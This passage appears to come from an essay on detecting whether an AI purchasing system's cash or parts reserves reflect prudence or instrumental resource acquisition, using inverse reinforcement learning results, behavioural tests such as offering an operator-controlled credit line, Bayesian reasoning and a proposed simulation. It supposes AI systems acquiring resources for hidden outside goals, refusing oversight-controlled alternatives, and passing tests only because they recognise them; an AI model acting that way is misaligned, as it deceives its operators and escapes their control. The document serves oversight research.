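An overseer may still need these probabilities after watching a system for a long time, because its behaviour may not reveal what it wants. Computer scientists call the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. They represent those goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation according to how much the agent values it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the main difficulty, which is that the same behaviour can be optimal for many reward functions.

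Suppose a purchasing system keeps $50,000 in cash when it could have bought gearboxes. If the system chooses well, we learn that keeping the cash served its goal at least as well as buying the gearboxes would have. That goal could be supplying the factory, provided gearboxes are always available to buy. It could also be renting servers next year or having a high closing balance. The choice is also consistent with a system that values every outcome equally, as any choice would be.

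Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent's choices don't reveal whether it counts its reward in dollars or cents, but this ambiguity is harmless. The more serious problem is that two quite different goals may produce the same behavior in one environment. They propose watching the agent in several environments that the experimenter chooses. If the experimenter can freely set how actions lead to outcomes, a small number of environments is enough to recover any reward function that isn't constant.

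In the gearbox case, the experimenter could announce that the only supplier will close next month. A system whose goal is to keep the factory running should then buy gearboxes, while one saving for servers should keep its cash. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that two environments are typically enough under its assumptions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also finds that one environment is too few, but that a single environment that changes over time could be enough if the agent adapts and its goal stays fixed. An overseer can learn a good deal from one purchasing system by watching how it responds when its market changes.

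These methods assume that the agent plans well, or at least that we know what kind of mistakes it makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A warehouse full of unwanted gearboxes could come from a system that aims to keep costs low but plans badly, one that aims to collect gearboxes and plans well, or even one that aims to make the factory fail and always makes the worst possible choice for that goal.

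Observing more purchases may not help, because each of these pairs can fit the new purchases too. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description barely longer. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about inferring human preferences, but the same argument applies to the 80% and 20% in the worked example, which already depend on assumptions about how competently each kind of system plans.

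Even a competent system with a known score can be hard to predict in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments. Its patients then start taking another drug that keeps their blood pressure fixed. Two internal models of the disease fit all the earlier data but imply opposite treatments for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the advantage that the AI expects from one treatment could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose. The paper also shows that in other cases an observer can rule out some of the AI's possible decisions.

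*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a reward function inferred from an agent's behaviour can explain that behaviour perfectly in one environment, yet give almost no information about what the agent values in another where actions have different effects. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. A purchasing system's spotless record with approved suppliers may therefore be little evidence of what it would do with a cloud account.

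Together these results show that an overseer cannot infer a unique goal from a ledger without assumptions about how the system plans, but can still learn something from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair", since a few assumptions about planning and reward may be enough to infer the rest. An overseer can get some of those assumptions from the system's instructions, its training, and simulator runs that show how well it plans. Ramachandran and Amir showed how to combine prior knowledge with an agent's actions to calculate a probability for each possible reward function, which is a more detailed version of the calculation above.

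The overseer may not need to settle on a single explanation for the surplus. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if every remaining candidate leads to the same result in the application at hand. If every plausible explanation for a $2 million surplus calls for a lower spending limit, the controller can lower the limit without knowing which is true.

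### What happens to the reserve when circumstances change?

A prudent system holds a reserve to protect its task, so the reserve should change when the task's need for protection changes. An acquisitive system has other reasons to hold the same assets. That difference suggests four tests, but a prudent system can fail any of them:

| Test | What prudence predicts | Innocent reasons for failing |
|---|---|---|
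| Uncertainty falls | The reserve shrinks | The system has no information about the change yet, or cancelling contracts is expensive |
| Flexibility grows | Purchases level off | The system's score leaves out their cost, or one more link would complete a chain |
| A disruption occurs | The system spends the reserve on the disruption | Nobody is selling the missing part, or a worse shortage may follow |
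| The task ends | The system gives up the reserve | The company still owes customers repairs, or nobody has told the system that the task is over |

Inventory theory predicts how far a reserve should shrink when demand becomes less variable. If four machines share a buffer of 329 motors and the standard deviation of demand for each halves, the buffer should fall to about 165. A system that cuts it to 300 has moved in the right direction but still holds about 135 motors that the overseer can't explain.

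The criterion overlooks that failing to shrink after the risk has passed is stronger evidence against a fungible reserve, such as cash, than against a stock of gearboxes. A prudent system may keep surplus gearboxes because each would bring only $100 as scrap and a customer might still want one, whereas cash keeps its full value when the system hands it back. The main innocent explanation for keeping the cash is that the finance department is slow to return money once it has taken it, which would make a prudent system hesitate to give any up.

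The disruption test is probably the weakest of the four. Companies' cash holdings fall after disruptions, as one would expect of a reserve, but an acquisitive system also has a reason to spend, because its operators may replace it if it lets the assembly line stop. An overseer should look at what the system bought, since emergency freight helps the factory and a long contract for computing power probably doesn't.

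The end of the task gives a cleaner comparison. Once the company has built the last machine of a model and met its obligations to customers, a reserve for that model no longer protects against anything. A prudent system should release the money and let any option on production capacity expire. This evidence may come years too late, but an overseer could get some of it sooner by giving the system a small project with a fixed end date and its own budget, then checking what is left in the account a week after the project closes.

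### Would the system accept protection that it does not control?

An overseer can also offer to replace the reserve. The packaging-machine maker's controller could ask the system to return its extra $2 million in exchange for a credit line of the same size, which the treasury department would release for emergency purchases. For gearboxes, the equivalent is 40 guaranteed units at the supplier's warehouse that a manager can call in. If the protection is equal, a system that aims only to keep the assembly line running loses nothing by accepting, while an acquisitive system would lose the ability to spend the money on other things.

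The offer also lets an overseer estimate how much money the system would give up to keep control of the cash. Suppose the extra cash prevents $300,000 a year in expected losses from stoppages, and holding it idle costs 8% a year, or $160,000. The cash is then worth a net $140,000 a year to the company. Suppose also that the credit line costs almost nothing until the system draws on it, but works only 95% of the time. The credit line is then worth $285,000 a year, so a system that refuses it gives up $145,000 a year to keep control of the money. On these figures, a prudent system should accept any credit line that works at least 47% of the time.

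That conclusion depends on how the system is scored. If the score leaves out the cost of idle cash, the system will value its own reserve at $300,000 and the credit line at $285,000, so it will refuse the offer even if it has no aim beyond the factory. An overseer has to include that cost in the score before offering the credit line, or the test will mostly detect flawed scoring.

A prudent system may also have good reason to doubt the offer. The treasury may take three days to approve a payment when the factory has only two days of stock. Banks may withdraw credit in the same crisis that stops the factory. Yang and colleagues faced a similar problem in their tool-choice test, so they confirmed that every tool was sufficient and removed scenarios whose wording made the narrower tools look weak. An overseer could let the system make several trial withdrawals, including one on a weekend, and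 describe both kinds of protection in equally neutral terms.

Accepting the offer doesn't prove prudence. A system that recognises the test may accept because refusing would look bad. It may also expect to draw on the credit line for its own purposes, so the treasury has to check that each payment goes to the shortage the system reported.

### A second test helps most if it is independent

Suppose 80% of acquisitive systems and 8% of prudent ones would refuse the credit line. The likelihood ratio is 10. If refusal has nothing to do with whether a prudent system has a surplus, the overseer can multiply the two ratios:

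1/99 × 4 × 10 = 40/99

The posterior probability of acquisition is 40 ÷ 139, or about 29%. Together the two results are much more informative than the surplus alone, although the system is still more likely to be prudent than acquisitive. If the system accepts the credit line instead, the probability falls to about 0.9%, slightly below the original prior.

The two results may have a common cause, however. A prudent system whose suppliers demand immediate payment has reason both to hold extra cash and to refuse a slow credit line. Suppose that 32% of the prudent systems with a surplus would refuse, compared with 2% of those without one. The overall refusal rate among prudent systems is still 8%. But the overseer already knows this system has a surplus, so the relevant ratio is 80 ÷ 32, or 2.5, and the posterior is only about 9%.

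Repeated observations of a surplus can mislead an overseer. If a surplus appears in four quarterly reports and the overseer multiplies the odds of instrumental acquisition by 4 each time, the probability climbs from 1% to 72%. But a factory with a good reason for flexible reserves will usually have the same reason next quarter, so the later reports add little evidence. The overseer would learn more by watching the system before and after its circumstances change.

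Error also weakens the combined evidence from a surplus and a refusal. In the earlier case, 10% of systems are faulty. If half of those would refuse the credit line whether or not they have a surplus, the probabilities after both a surplus and a refusal are 14% for acquisition, 55% for error and 31% for prudence. The likelihood ratio of 10 compares acquisition only with prudence, and refusal distinguishes acquisition from error much less well. Correcting the score and repeating the offer would help more than collecting further evidence against prudence.

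### An experiment that could test the criterion

All the likelihoods above are invented, but an experiment could estimate them. It could simulate a factory that makes four products, where an agent divides a budget each quarter among parts that fit only one product, parts that fit all four, cash, and computing credits.

The researchers would give different agents different objectives:

- **Prudent agents** maximise the factory's profit after all costs, including the cost of idle reserves.
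- **Acquisitive agents with an unknown project** also earn a reward for completing an outside project, which the simulation draws at random near the end.
- **Acquisitive agents with a known project** earn the same reward but learn what the project is at the start.
- **Faulty agents** have no aim beyond the factory, but their score omits the cost of leftovers or their forecast exaggerates how much demand varies.

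The acquisitive agents' instructions should not mention cash. If the researchers rewarded agents for holding money, the experiment would assume its own conclusion. Agents that know their project from the start are important to test because they can buy exactly what it needs. If they accumulate specialised equipment instead of cash, the criterion will miss them.

Four features of the simulation would vary. The correlation between demands would be 0 or 0.75, and the horizon would be one or eight quarters. General-purpose reserves would cost the same as specific ones or 20% more, and an operator-held credit line would be available or not. That makes 16 conditions, so with four groups of agents and 30 runs of each combination, the experiment would need 1,920 runs.

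| Change | Prudent agents | Acquisitive agents with an unknown project |
|---|---|---|
| Demands become more correlated | Hold fewer shared parts | Keep a reserve for the project |
| The horizon lengthens | May hold more general-purpose assets | May also hold more |
| General-purpose reserves become dearer | Buy fewer, as far as the factory can manage without them | Keep buying while the project is worth the extra cost |
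| A credit line becomes available | Give up most of their cash | Keep cash that the credit line would not let them spend on the project |

A longer horizon would probably do little to separate the groups, but it would let researchers watch what happens to the reserves as the factory's work ends.

The experiment also needs to check whether agents buy credits regardless of their usefulness. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared two permitted shortcuts, one that helped with the task and one that didn't. Similarly, some runs here could offer computing credits that neither the factory nor any outside project can use. If agents buy these as often as useful credits, their purchases are more likely to reflect confusion than hedging or acquisition.

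*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, calls for proper control conditions, clearer theories, fewer anecdotes and less unwarranted talk of mental states. Following that advice, researchers should settle on a definition of a general-purpose surplus before the first run. Scorers should not know which agent built each stockpile, and should record "holds $300,000 above estimated need" rather than "hoards". They should score every run twice, once with a model of need that treats each product separately and once with one that allows for pooling. The difference would show how many false alarms come from the overseer's model of need.

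Language models may only act out an objective that researchers give them in a prompt, and they may behave differently if they recognise a test. Researchers would avoid both problems by training small planning agents from scratch on each objective, but they would learn less about commercial systems. Testing both kinds of agent would show whether the pattern depends on how researchers set the objective.

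Suppose a general-purpose surplus appears in 384 of the 480 runs by acquisitive agents with an unknown project, and in 96 of the 480 runs by prudent agents. The likelihood ratio is 4, with a 95% interval from about 3.3 to 4.8 if the runs are independent. That would support the half of the weak form that concerns general-purpose assets. Supporting the other half would require parts surpluses to be more common among prudent agents than among acquisitive ones. For the criterion to be useful in ordinary factories, both patterns should also hold when demands are uncorrelated and the horizon is long, because prudent agents then have the most reason to stay flexible.

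The strong form would need far more evidence. People who saw only the composition of each surplus would have to correctly identify nearly every agent's objective, including those of the faulty agents and the agents that knew their project in advance.

A precisely estimated likelihood ratio close to 1 in most conditions would refute the weak form as a general rule. So would a ratio below 1, which could happen if acquisitive agents mostly buy equipment for a particular project while prudent agents keep cash. If the ratio is well above 1 only when demands are highly correlated and the horizon is short, the criterion would hold only for a narrow class of factories.
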